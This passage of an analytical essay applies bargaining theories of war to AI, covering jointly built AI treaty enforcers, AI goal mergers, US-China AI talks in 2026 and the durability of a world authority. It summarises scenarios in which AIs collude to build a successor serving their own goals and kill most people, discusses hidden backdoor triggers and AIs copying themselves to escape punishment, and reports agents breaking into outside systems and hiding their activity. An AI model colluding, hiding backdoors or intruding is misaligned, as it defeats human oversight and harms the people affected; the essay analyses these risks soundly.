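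This assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize, but some prizes look indivisible. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon pointed out that the candidates could in principle have taken turns, although custom and domestic politics ruled it out. States could also draw lots for a prize, but Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the real difficulty is getting them to abide by the result. Suppose A has a 70 percent chance of winning the draw and the same chance of winning a war. If A could go to war after losing the draw, its total chance of getting the prize would be 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, so B would have little reason to accept the draw.

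Fearon concluded that rational states fight mainly because they hide information from each other or because they can't commit to a deal. Suppose A expects to win with probability 0.7, B expects to win with probability 0.6, and each expects fighting to lose it the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize. A will want at least 0.6 of the prize and B at least 0.5, which adds up to more than the whole prize. Sharing their estimates may not help, since each side gains by exaggerating its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Russia underestimated Japan's army. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about it, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might no longer have worked.

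### When one side is getting stronger

States that agree about their relative strength can still go to war because they cannot commit to a deal. Suppose the prize is now worth 1 every year, and both states value next year's prize at 0.9 of this year's. The whole stream is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 today. The winner of a war takes all of it, and war does 0.5 worth of damage to each side. A and B are equally strong this year, so each has an even chance of winning, and fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5 to B.

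From next year, however, A would win with probability 0.9. War would then be worth only 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 = 0.5 to B, the same as receiving 0.05 a year, so A would never have to offer more than that. The most A can do to prevent a war now is to let B have all of this year's prize. B would receive in total:

1 + 0.9 × 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 1.45

This is far below 4.5, so B attacks. Yet both states would do better than war if B permanently received any share between 0.45 and 0.55. An equal split, for example, would be worth 5 to each. A would promise such a share to avoid being attacked, but B knows that nobody could stop A from taking 0.95 from next year on. B fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. As Fearon stressed, it need not expect an invasion.

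Powell's analysis shows that B would go to war even if A didn't drive a hard bargain. If B later received everything the two states saved by not fighting, A would still insist on the 0.85 a year that war could bring it. B would get 0.15 a year and a total of 2.35, well below 4.5. B's choice depends on how fast power shifts compared with the savings from peace. If A's chance of winning rose only to 0.55, B could expect 0.4 a year later on. With all of this year's prize as well, its total would be 4.6, and it would choose peace.

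German leaders had a similar fear in 1914, when Russia's army was growing. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Germany and Austria could not have enforced that promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon thought this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, though he doubted that it caused the war by itself.

### An enforcer that both sides build

Within a country, people can rely on contracts because courts and police act against anyone who breaks them. An authority that could guarantee B half the prize forever would prevent the war in the example. Great powers have never trusted a human institution with that much force. The officials of such an institution would come from particular countries, and their successors might have other loyalties. An AI could in principle follow the same rules indefinitely, and both powers could take part in building it.

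Each side could inspect the AI's weights, and the two could hold them in joint custody so that neither could run or change the system without the other's key. Such an AI might also solve the information problem, because states could show it secrets they would never show each other. Russia and Japan, for instance, could have let it examine both armies and report only the probable result of a war.

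Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, proposed a closer union, in which AIs combine their goals. Two companies that merge save the cost of dealing with each other but become harder to manage. Two AIs could avoid most of both costs by building a third AI and handing over everything they owned. The new AI would try to maximise a weighted average of their goals:

*U* = *wU*ᴬ + (1 − *w*)*U*ᴮ

Here *U*ᴬ and *U*ᴮ are the scores that the original AIs give an outcome, and *w* is the weight they agree on. With equal weights, the new AI would prefer an outcome that they score 7 and 7 to one that they score 10 and 2. The original AIs would only have to check the new AI while they were building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what an existing AI was running, and suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

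Minds that can't merge might instead rewrite their own goals to match, perhaps with a trusted third party to check the changes. Dai noticed that this process could stop once only two groups remained, since there would be no third party left. Two remaining superpowers would have the same problem.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, explores how states might use a jointly built AI. In one of its endings, the United States and China build huge arsenals of drones and missiles, then agree in 2029 to stop. Their superintelligent AIs design a common successor, Consensus-1, which is meant to help both countries flourish. Each country replaces its old AI with Consensus-1 under international monitoring. But the two AIs never shared their makers' goals and have designed Consensus-1 to serve their own, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

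*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes the hardware in more detail. Consensus-1 enforces an arms-control treaty and has to run on most of the world's AI chips. New chips that can run only Consensus-1 take nearly a year to make in sufficient numbers. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data constantly, so cutting the cables prevents training but still lets the chips answer users' questions. Inspectors can confirm both measures by looking. Later, tamper-resistant devices check what the servers are doing, and the cables can be reconnected.

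The governments in this scenario hope that secret computing power stays below 5 percent of the total. But if only 10 percent remains in legal use, a hidden 5 percent would be half the size of the legal supply, and its cables would still be intact. A small error in counting chips could therefore allow a dangerous secret project.

The AIs that negotiate the treaty also divide outer space among themselves and build that agreement into Consensus-1. Only the highest levels of the American government know about it. Both scenarios illustrate the same weakness in the proposal, which is that governments would depend on advanced AIs to design and check the enforcer, and those AIs might have interests of their own. The scenarios are fictional, so we can't infer from them how likely such a betrayal is.

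### Can anyone tell what the enforcer will do?

Two governments could easily confirm that they had the same system. A digital fingerprint of the weights changes if anyone alters a single number, so each side could check that the installed AI was the one it had tested. But the fingerprint doesn't show how the AI will behave, and at present nobody can work out everything a model will do from its weights. The AI enforcer might pass years of tests and still contain a hidden instruction to favour one side when it received a certain signal.

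Building the system jointly would not remove this danger, because one side could tamper with the training data or software. Any tool for detecting tampering would need checking too. Rivalry would help, since Chinese and American inspectors would each search hard for the other side's back doors. But if both teams relied on AIs that were secretly cooperating, as in *AI 2027*, both might find nothing.

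However, the enforcer doesn't have to be perfect, only better than the alternative. In the example of shifting power, a guaranteed half share is worth 5 to B and fighting now is worth 4.5. Let *q* be the probability that the enforcer secretly serves A and will leave B with nothing. B should accept it if:

5(1 − *q*) > 4.5

B can therefore tolerate a risk of up to 10 percent. If the losses from war were 3 instead of 0.5, fighting would be worth only 2, and B could tolerate a risk of up to 60 percent. So states facing a nuclear war might reasonably accept an enforcer they only half trusted.

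A very destructive war may also remove the stronger side's reason to offer a fair deal. If war did 4.5 worth of damage to B, fighting would be worth only 0.5 to it. A could then keep B from fighting by giving it slightly more than half of this year's prize and nothing afterwards. The argument that every power would want an enforcer holds only if the weaker ones can still make a believable threat to fight.

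AI may also make it harder for states to judge one another's strength. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to a conflict between AI systems and people, in which he expected disagreements about strength to be especially likely, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. Governments that rely on AI for defence would have similar trouble judging each other. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show which algorithms it runs, and a developer may keep its best model secret. Spies inside the leading projects could reduce the uncertainty.

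### Merged goals and incompatible demands

Two months after proposing mergers, Dai (2008) described a problem with them in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. In his example, one AI wants at least 60 percent of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants at least 60 percent turned into staples, and neither gains anything from less. If paperclips had an 80 percent chance of success and staples 75 percent, a merged AI that gave the goals equal weight would always choose paperclips. The staple AI would foresee this and refuse to merge. The merged AI would never choose between the goals by coin toss, though that would be fairer, because always choosing paperclips has a higher expected score.

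Different beliefs can have a similar effect. In Dai's second example, two AIs find a locked safe, and each is 90 percent sure of a different combination. The contents are worth 3, and trying a combination costs a dollar that would be worth 2 if spent elsewhere. On its own, each AI would try its combination, expecting to gain 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 percent chance, expect only 1.35 from trying one, and leave the safe shut. Both AIs would therefore rather stay separate.

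Dai concluded that AIs might still agree to merge into a single AI that broke the standard rules of rational choice. States would find it simpler not to merge their goals. No government can write down everything it wants as a formula, but two governments could agree that an enforcer should divide a resource equally or toss a coin for it.

They would still have to agree on the shares. In the earlier example, A and B both gain if B gets anything from 0.45 to 0.55, but each wants the end of the range that favours it. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) explains how two AIs could end up fighting over such a choice even if they had no private information and could make completely credible commitments.

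The ability to make binding commitments could prevent wars over broken promises, but it might also cause a war if two AIs commit to incompatible demands. Before they bargain, each AI can bind itself to a rule, such as never accepting less than half. Committing early to a high demand helps an AI if the other learns of it in time and gives way. To protect itself, the other AI may refuse to receive messages until it has made its own commitment. If both do this, one might commit to demanding 50 percent and the other 70 percent. Each then does whatever it has committed to do if talks fail, which could mean war.

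More flexible commitments could reduce the danger. An AI might demand everything if it could prove that the other AI would give way, and otherwise settle for half. One reader of the post suggested limited penalties. If both sides demanded 51 percent and each punished the other according to its own shortfall, each would end up with 47 percent, wasting 6 percent of the prize but avoiding a fight.

States can also settle on an obvious dividing line, or "focal point", such as an existing border or an equal share. Goldstein worried that people and AIs would share few focal points, but two governments share many. Disagreement over shares is therefore probably a smaller obstacle than enforcement. Inside countries, where courts can enforce the result, people settle most disputes over shares without violence.

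### Would there be time to build it?

In the example of shifting power, B chose peace when A's chance of winning rose to 0.55 but attacked when it was about to rise to 0.9. An intelligence explosion could bring the larger change within months. Once a state had a decisive lead, nobody could make it keep its earlier promises, so its rivals might attack before it gained that lead, even if they would have welcomed a share of the benefits.

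A first-strike advantage would make talks more dangerous. In the earlier example of a single prize, each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. If A would win with probability 0.85 by attacking first but only 0.55 if B attacked first, A would rather attack than accept less than 0.75 of the prize. B would rather attack than let A have more than 0.65, so no split keeps both from attacking. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages had often been this decisive, and thought they mostly made other causes of war worse. A surprise cyberattack that disabled a rival's AI might be an exception. Powell added that a state that chooses to negotiate gives its rival a chance to strike first, which shifts power toward the rival just as faster economic growth would.

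The rivals would therefore need a way to slow the shift while they built the enforcer. Fearon noted that a rising state can sometimes avoid attack by limiting or sharing the sources of its new strength. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) showed that shifts in power never cause war in a model where states have complete information and can negotiate over what makes them powerful. States already create demilitarised zones and abandon weapons programmes for this purpose. With AI, they could limit or share computing power.

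This remedy also makes the AI enforcer less necessary. If governments can count each other's chips reliably, they may be able to prevent a dangerous shift without giving any machine authority over them. Without reliable counts, they will struggle to find a secret project that could later overpower the enforcer.

Governments could also train their AIs to refuse to help conquer other countries, and let foreign inspectors verify this. But whoever holds a model's weights can usually retrain it, so the inspectors would need continuing access. Better lie detection could show that a leader intends to keep a treaty, but not whether the next leader will.

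Fast AI progress gives states more reason to negotiate, because they have more to lose. A state that sees a rival approaching a decisive lead can demand terms while its own threats are still credible. It could also attack then. The outcome may depend on whether the rivals have a workable way to limit their power before the crisis begins.

### Leaders with their own interests

A deal may be good for two countries but bad for the people who run them. Powell considered the case of leaders who are more likely to stay in power if they win a war. Suppose a ruler enjoys everything the state gains while he is in office and nothing afterwards, and has a 50 percent chance of keeping power in peacetime but a 90 percent chance after a victory. His country would win with probability 0.7, and the war would destroy a tenth of the prize. War is then worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.567 of the prize to him, while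 peace is worth at most 0.5, even if the other country gives up the entire prize. An enforcer that guaranteed only the borders wouldn't change his mind. It would also have to protect his position at home, which his opponents might reasonably resist.

Handing weapons to a jointly built machine could seem less absurd to a president than it may today once armies and economies depend on AI, because leaders would already be trusting such systems with critical work every day. The same systems might negotiate the deal and explain why it was better than the alternative. A leader who relied on them for both would have no independent advice.

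Countries outside the talks could also lose. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, rival European governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory, with no African representatives present. Two AI powers could similarly settle their rivalry by dividing what belonged to others. If the AIs were loyal to the leaders personally, the two powers' own citizens could lose too.

### Small agreements first

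AIs may get better at coordinating only gradually. Current systems can't merge, and teams of copies of one model often work together badly. If coordination improves slowly, rival states could start by letting AI inspectors verify compliance with a single limit on chips, then extend the inspectors' powers if that went well. People might also notice a group of cooperating AIs gaining influence and limit the group before it became too strong.

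An agreement could also grow very quickly once the powers found terms they all accepted, because each might prefer to settle the military balance for good rather than leave it open to later challenges. The record of international institutions gives some reason for doubt, since great powers have kept their vetoes on security through decades of cooperation. But they have never had the option of an enforcer that both sides had built and tested, so the record may be a poor guide.

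Some agreements could even be harder for AIs to keep than for people. A program that breaks a contract might escape punishment by copying itself to computers around the world, while a person has a body and usually an address. AIs may also differ from one another more than people do, which would make their behaviour harder to predict.

### Would the enforcer be a singleton?

A treaty could use AI for enforcement and still leave the world multipolar. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, a newer scenario from Kokotajlo's team in which the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade of making AI safe and spreading its power widely, and the process remains reversible. If either country can still withdraw, the treaty can't prevent threats to its own supremacy, so it isn't a singleton. It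 would be more like the Montreal Protocol with much stricter inspections.

| What the parties create | Could a great power break away? | Singleton? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who report violations | Yes | No |
| An AI that switches off forbidden chips | Yes, if it can replace the chips or attack the system | No |
| An AI with forces stronger than any state's | No | Probably, even if its rules are narrow |
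| A merged AI that owns everything its makers had | No, if all the great powers joined | Yes |

An AI strong enough to stop the United States or China from leaving, and to defeat any state outside the treaty, would have the first of Bostrom's two powers. It would probably also have the second, even if it never taxed anyone or moved a border, because no army could stop it from doing either.

Someone could object that an AI that can't break its rules can't really levy taxes. If so, whether the arrangement is a singleton depends on who can change the rules. If the great powers can change them together, they and the AI jointly form the top authority, with the AI as their police force. If nobody can change them, no agency can control taxation or territory, and the world has a permanent restriction on war without a full singleton.

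It is harder to say whether an AI that controls only advanced chips would be a singleton. As long as nuclear weapons can still decide a war, a great power could bomb the AI's data centres and leave the treaty. If every effective weapon later came to depend on those chips, the AI would control every army, and the treaty could create a singleton even though its terms had not changed.

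## Are states moving toward shared authority over advanced AI?

Governments talk to one another about advanced AI more than they did a year ago, but by early December 2026 neither the United States nor China had accepted any outside authority over its own AI. European Union members have given a common institution power over AI developers, though they build few of the leading models. Almost everything else that governments and companies have agreed to is voluntary.

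### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but the talks did not become regular. They tried again in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, he and Donald Trump agreed to continue the talks and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

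ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are nearly identical. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", while Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue". The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", and Beijing promised one "in November 2026". According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no start date for the channel for communicating about AI incidents, and did not explain which incidents it would cover or what the two sides would tell each other.

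A warning channel gives neither country any authority over the other, but it could prevent a war. If an AI agent built in one country shut down a hospital in the other, a quick call might keep the victim from mistaking an accident for an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other.

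The talks were supposed to go further in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their meeting might count as the "exchange" that the White House had promised, though it lasted only an hour and also covered trade, Iran and much else. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the dialogue's next session, but it is unclear whether that session took place.

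The dialogue is also fragile because it is part of the trade negotiations. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapsed, the AI talks might stop for reasons unrelated to AI.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments. Neither can make rules, and both exclude military uses. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argued in 2026 that the UN generally can't override the political will of sovereign states on technology, and that its practice of deciding by consensus tends to weaken agreements.

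### Pledges without enforcement

Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that a human should take part in any major military decision involving AI. This is the most ambitious promise the United States and China have made to each other on AI so far. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed only that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

However, the new understanding did not appear in any written statement after the meeting, as VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain "under human control" but set no specific limit on weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or someone would have to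 confirm each strike. If approving the operation were enough, an army could let machines choose thousands of targets and still comply.

Promises by companies have a similar weakness. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". No other government signed, so it gave no country a say over another's AI.

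Some of the same executives had asked for more two weeks earlier. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators do little to slow a company down, so it can accept them without falling behind, but a company that slowed down alone could lose its lead. The commitment problem predicts this choice, and the companies would probably need a government to make a slowdown binding on all of them.

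The American government does not want a role in governing advanced AI, at least internationally. Trump said in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. But Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, urged Congress that month to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, after Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a warning about humanity losing control.

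### Where binding rules exist

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest case in which states have pooled authority over advanced AI. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, and no national government can veto the fine. The Act also applies to American companies that sell in Europe, but a company could withhold a model from Europe and still build it elsewhere. EU members also gave up less by pooling authority than the United States or China would. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson counted only one important European AI company, France's Mistral, whose best model stood 114th on a ranking of language models.

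The American government has much less power over its own developers. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to limit what individual states could do to regulate AI and not to create a new federal body to regulate it. In June Trump signed an order asking some developers to submit powerful models for government review 30 days before release, but they may refuse. Ferguson put the budget of the federal centre that tests AI at $10 million, less than a senior researcher at a leading company can earn.

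A government can't make credible international commitments about what its AI companies will do if it can't inspect their work. Chatham House points out that regulators mostly lack the computers, staff and legal power to examine private models themselves. The US government could acquire all three by passing and funding a law, so the obstacle is largely political.

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed it. The treaty requires states that ratify it to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But it excludes national defence, and it lets each state exempt activities that protect national security and decide how to apply the treaty's principles to private companies. China took no part in negotiating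 it.

The toughest cross-border rules are one-sided. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. According to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, the new limits targeted Chinese companies that rented computing power in Southeast Asia to train their models. Beijing called the move "economic coercion". The United States was acting as a hegemon. Because it and its allies control the supply of the best chips, it can withhold them from China, but it cannot control what China builds with the chips it has.

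### Three proposals for joint control

States would share the most power in a joint project. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed that one international institution develop advanced AI while everyone else stopped. Member states would give up the right to build such systems themselves and share control of whatever the consortium built.

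The consortium's members would first have to agree on how to divide the votes. Suppose the United States contributed 16 times as much computing power as China, in line with the estimate by 80,000 Hours. If votes were proportional to contributions, the United States would have 94 percent of the two countries' combined votes, and China would have little reason to join. With equal votes, the United States would give up its lead. A compromise might suit both, but the stakes would be unusually high because a consortium that built superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage over every government, including those of its members.

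An inspection agency would leave AI development to countries and companies. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could require audits, inspect systems and restrict how developers used them. The power to restrict use goes beyond the nuclear model, since the atomic agency can report a violation but can't stop it. Chatham House thinks that China could not accept outside access to its models' weights and training, and that the United States sees no reason to limit its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home. Inspections limited to counting chips would be less intrusive but less informative.

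The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction, proposed halting its development in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train any model, keep large groups of chips in monitored facilities and restrict some research. Nobody would have superintelligence, so the members would not need to agree on who controlled it. But they would have to stop outsiders from building it, by force if necessary, and so would be claiming authority over states that never joined.

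| Proposal | What states would hand over | What they would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Joint AGI project | The right to build AGI separately, and sole control of the result | Their armies, taxes and territory, at least at first |
| Inspection agency | Secrecy about large AI projects, and perhaps the last word on using a model | Their own AI projects |
| Treaty halting superintelligence | The right to build it, and free use of large groups of chips | Existing AI and weapons |

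The halt would require the most restraint from the great powers, but only the joint project would create a body that might later rule them. Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" seems to exclude all of these arrangements for now. A later president could be more open to them, especially if rivals were closer to catching up.

### Ferguson's two races

Ferguson argued for an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China, a more modest step than any of these proposals. He described two races that nobody controls, one among about five American companies for a huge new market and the other between the two superpowers for military and economic dominance. He thought easing the superpower race would also calm the corporate one.

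The race between the superpowers worried Ferguson more. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model that could find serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Ferguson expected the United States to have such a model at least six months before China did, and he compared this period to the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. In May, Anthropic urged the US government to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by denying China computing power.

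China's leaders might respond by acting before the gap grew. Ferguson suggested that they could start collecting customs duties on goods entering Taiwan and dare the United States to resist. Controlling the island would also give them control of the factories that make nearly all the most advanced chips. This is an example of the problem of shifting power, since China might prefer a dangerous confrontation now to accepting American terms later.

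No such confrontation had happened by early December, and Trump and Xi had met three times during the year. Half a year is too short to show that Ferguson was wrong about the danger, but his remedy would be difficult to carry out. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. An AI treaty today would either freeze China's disadvantage or let China catch up and end the American lead. Chris McGuire, a former American official, observed that China is close enough to believe it can still catch up, which gives it a further reason not to accept a freeze.

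Even successful arms control would not bring the world much closer to a single authority. The détente of the 1970s left both superpowers independent and able to withdraw from their treaties. By making rivalry less dangerous, a similar agreement on AI might even weaken the case for an authority over both countries.

### Does it take a crisis?

Chatham House argues that binding coordination on many aspects of AI is "close to impossible" until a crisis makes inaction unacceptable. Companies want to avoid expensive rules, governments want growth, and rivals don't trust one another to limit military uses. A financial collapse caused by AI, or an autonomous weapon that provoked a deadly response, could weaken these objections and force leaders to decide quickly. Chatham House cites as precedents the Chernobyl disaster, which led to new international rules on nuclear safety, and the 2008 financial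 crisis, which led to tighter rules for banks.

This applies Bostrom's premise about catastrophes to AI. The premise had a small test in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under evaluation broke into outside organisations' computer systems. In one case, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

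The incidents did lead to action. OpenAI paused some of its training, and by the end of September the United States had its voluntary accord and had agreed with China on an incident channel. Triolo thought an AI agent breaking into systems in either country would be a likely reason to use it. The incidents were probably not the only cause, since American and Chinese officials were already negotiating over trade and wanted results from the summit. No government gave up any power, but Bostrom's premise concerns catastrophes on the scale of war, so these break-ins are weak evidence against it.

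Chernobyl is a more useful comparison. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a treaty that requires states to report any nuclear accident likely to spread radiation across borders, including its time, place and probable cause. They moved quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had issued guidelines on reporting such accidents the year before. This supports Chatham House's advice to prepare institutions in advance, because people in a crisis tend to use whatever plans already exist. The American and Chinese governments agreed on their incident channel even faster after the summer's break-ins, but they didn't specify what each must report in comparable detail.

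The precedents Chatham House cites also show how limited such reforms can be. After Chernobyl, states accepted a duty to warn each other and later agreed on general safety principles, but each continued to license and inspect its own reactors. After 2008, central bankers and regulators agreed on how much capital banks should hold but let each country write and enforce its own rules. Both reforms were valuable, but neither created an authority that could overrule a great power. A serious AI accident might likewise lead to better warnings and common safety tests while leaving each government in charge of its own AI.

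A crisis can also push countries apart. In the autumn of 2026, a dispute over alleged Chinese spying connected to the chipmaker Nvidia led the United States to re-examine its chip controls, and Beijing rejected the allegations as a smear. If an AI system caused damage in both countries and both could see that it was an accident, their governments would have a common reason to act. But if the damage occurred in only one country and seemed to come from the other, they might break off contact when they most needed to talk.

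## Once formed, would a global authority last?

Large states have rarely lasted more than three centuries, but they all had rivals. Without rivals, a world authority might survive mistakes that would have destroyed an ordinary empire. It would still face revolts, power struggles and slow decay. The best argument that it could last indefinitely depends on AI systems staying loyal to it.

### How long do large states last?

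Taagepera measured how long each large polity kept more than half of its stable peak area. For the 78 major polities that had run their full course, the median was 130 years, with no trend over 5,000 years. Better administration and faster messages made states larger but not longer-lived. Only 16 lasted 300 years or more, including the Parthian and Sassanid empires of Iran, which Taagepera counted as one polity lasting 700 years, and the Ottoman Empire, which lasted 390.

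He tracked territory rather than governments, so Muscovy, the Soviet Union and today's Russia count as one polity. By the same standard, a world authority would count as surviving a coup that replaced its leaders but kept the world united. His measure is too generous in another respect. An empire still counts as lasting after losing a third of its land, but a world authority would no longer be a singleton if it lost a third of the Earth to a well-armed rebel state.

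Polities that grew quickly also tended to end sooner. If *R* is the number of years a polity took to grow from 20 to 80 percent of its peak area, its average duration *D* was roughly:

*D* = 25√*R*

A polity that took 100 years to grow would last about 250 years, and one that took 4 years would last about 50. This suggests that a global authority created quickly with AI's help might not last long, but the correlation is weak and the shortest growth times are the least reliable. Luck may explain part of the pattern. An empire that conquers half a continent in one generation has usually had a brilliant general or weak enemies, and it may not have either for long.

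### What ended them?

Taagepera didn't analyse why polities ended, but the notes to his data mention many conquests and revolts, and a few rulers' deaths. The table adds some other common causes.

| Cause | Example | Would a world authority face it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest | Spain conquered the Aztec and Inca empires | Only if a new rival arose |
| Secession | The Islamic Caliphate lost Spain in 756 and North Africa around 800 | Yes, but rebels would have no foreign allies |
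| Revolt | A rebellion that began in 1351 drove the Mongols out of China | Yes |
| Succession | Harsha's empire in northern India broke up soon after he died | Yes, if its rulers die |
| Elite conflict | The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 after a failed coup and a struggle between its leaders and Russia's | Yes |
| Slow decay | The Ottoman Empire lost Hungary, Greece, Algeria and Egypt in the two centuries after 1683 | Yes, but no neighbour could exploit it |

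Conquest is the only cause of collapse that a world authority would escape entirely. The other causes would also be less dangerous without rivals to arm rebels and seize land from states that are already weak. France, for example, helped the American colonies win independence from Britain.

States may also become more fragile with age. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, which allowed some states to persist for millennia. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) reports that the study covered 324 states and quotes one of the researchers, the archaeologist Tim Kohler. He thought droughts and other outside shocks were often just triggers, whose effect depended on conditions inside a society. If he is right,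 a world authority would avoid the trigger of foreign attack but could still grow fragile. The researchers haven't established what makes states age, so nobody knows whether a world authority would age similarly.

### What durability does to the forecast

Bostrom's hypothesis would come true even if a singleton formed and fell apart fifty years later. It is therefore useful to ask how much of the future humanity would spend under one. Suppose that a singleton forms with chance *f* in any century that begins without one, and dissolves with chance *d* in any century that begins with one. Let *s* be the long-run share of centuries with a singleton. Over a long enough period, formations and dissolutions must balance:

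(1 − *s*)*f* = *sd*, so *s* = *f*/(*f* + *d*)

If singletons had the same median life as Taagepera's polities, 130 years, their chance of surviving one century would be 0.5^(100/130), or 59 percent, so *d* would be 41 percent. A constant risk of this size fits his data quite well. It implies that 20 percent of polities last 300 years, and 16 of his 78 (21 percent) did.

The table uses an invented 5 percent for *f*. Its results are illustrations, not estimates, and they leave out extinction.

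| Formation per century (*f*) | Dissolution per century (*d*) | Long-run share of time under a singleton |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 41% | 11% |
| 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 98% |

With the same chance of forming, a singleton could exist only occasionally or most of the time, depending on *d*. The difference takes time to appear. After a thousand years, a world that starts without a singleton has an 11 percent chance of being under one if *d* is 41 percent, and about a 40 percent chance if *d* is 0.1 percent.

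Singletons would probably differ in how long they lasted. Suppose that nine in ten have a 41 percent chance of dissolving each century and the tenth has a 0.1 percent chance. The fragile ones last 2.4 centuries on average and the durable ones 1,000, so the overall average is about 102 centuries. With an average wait of 20 centuries for a new singleton, humanity would spend 102/122, or 84 percent, of its time under one in the long run. One could therefore expect any particular singleton to collapse soon and still expect humanity to spend most of its future under one. This requires only that a few singletons last extremely long and that humanity survives to form them.

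### Caplan on succession

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether a totalitarian government, one that tries to control nearly every part of life, could last very long. The worst regimes of the twentieth century did not. Nazi Germany lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China became less repressive after Stalin and Mao died because their successors did not want to rule the same way. Caplan concluded that a regime's survival depends mainly on succession.

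Successors can lose faith when they see how other societies live. In 1989 Boris Yeltsin, then a Soviet politician, visited an ordinary supermarket in Texas and was shaken by how much it had on its shelves. Two years later, he helped dissolve the Soviet Union. A regime could try to keep its future leaders away from such influences but would risk falling dangerously behind its rivals. A world government would not face this dilemma, since there would be no freer society to visit and no rival to fall behind. Caplan therefore wrote on Econlib in 2005 that, politically, "the great danger is movement in the direction of world government". He thought the main technological danger was anything that helped solve the problem of succession.

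In the chapter he guessed that there was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He raised this guess to 25 percent if the number of countries fell to one, and lowered it to 0.1 percent if the number did not fall.

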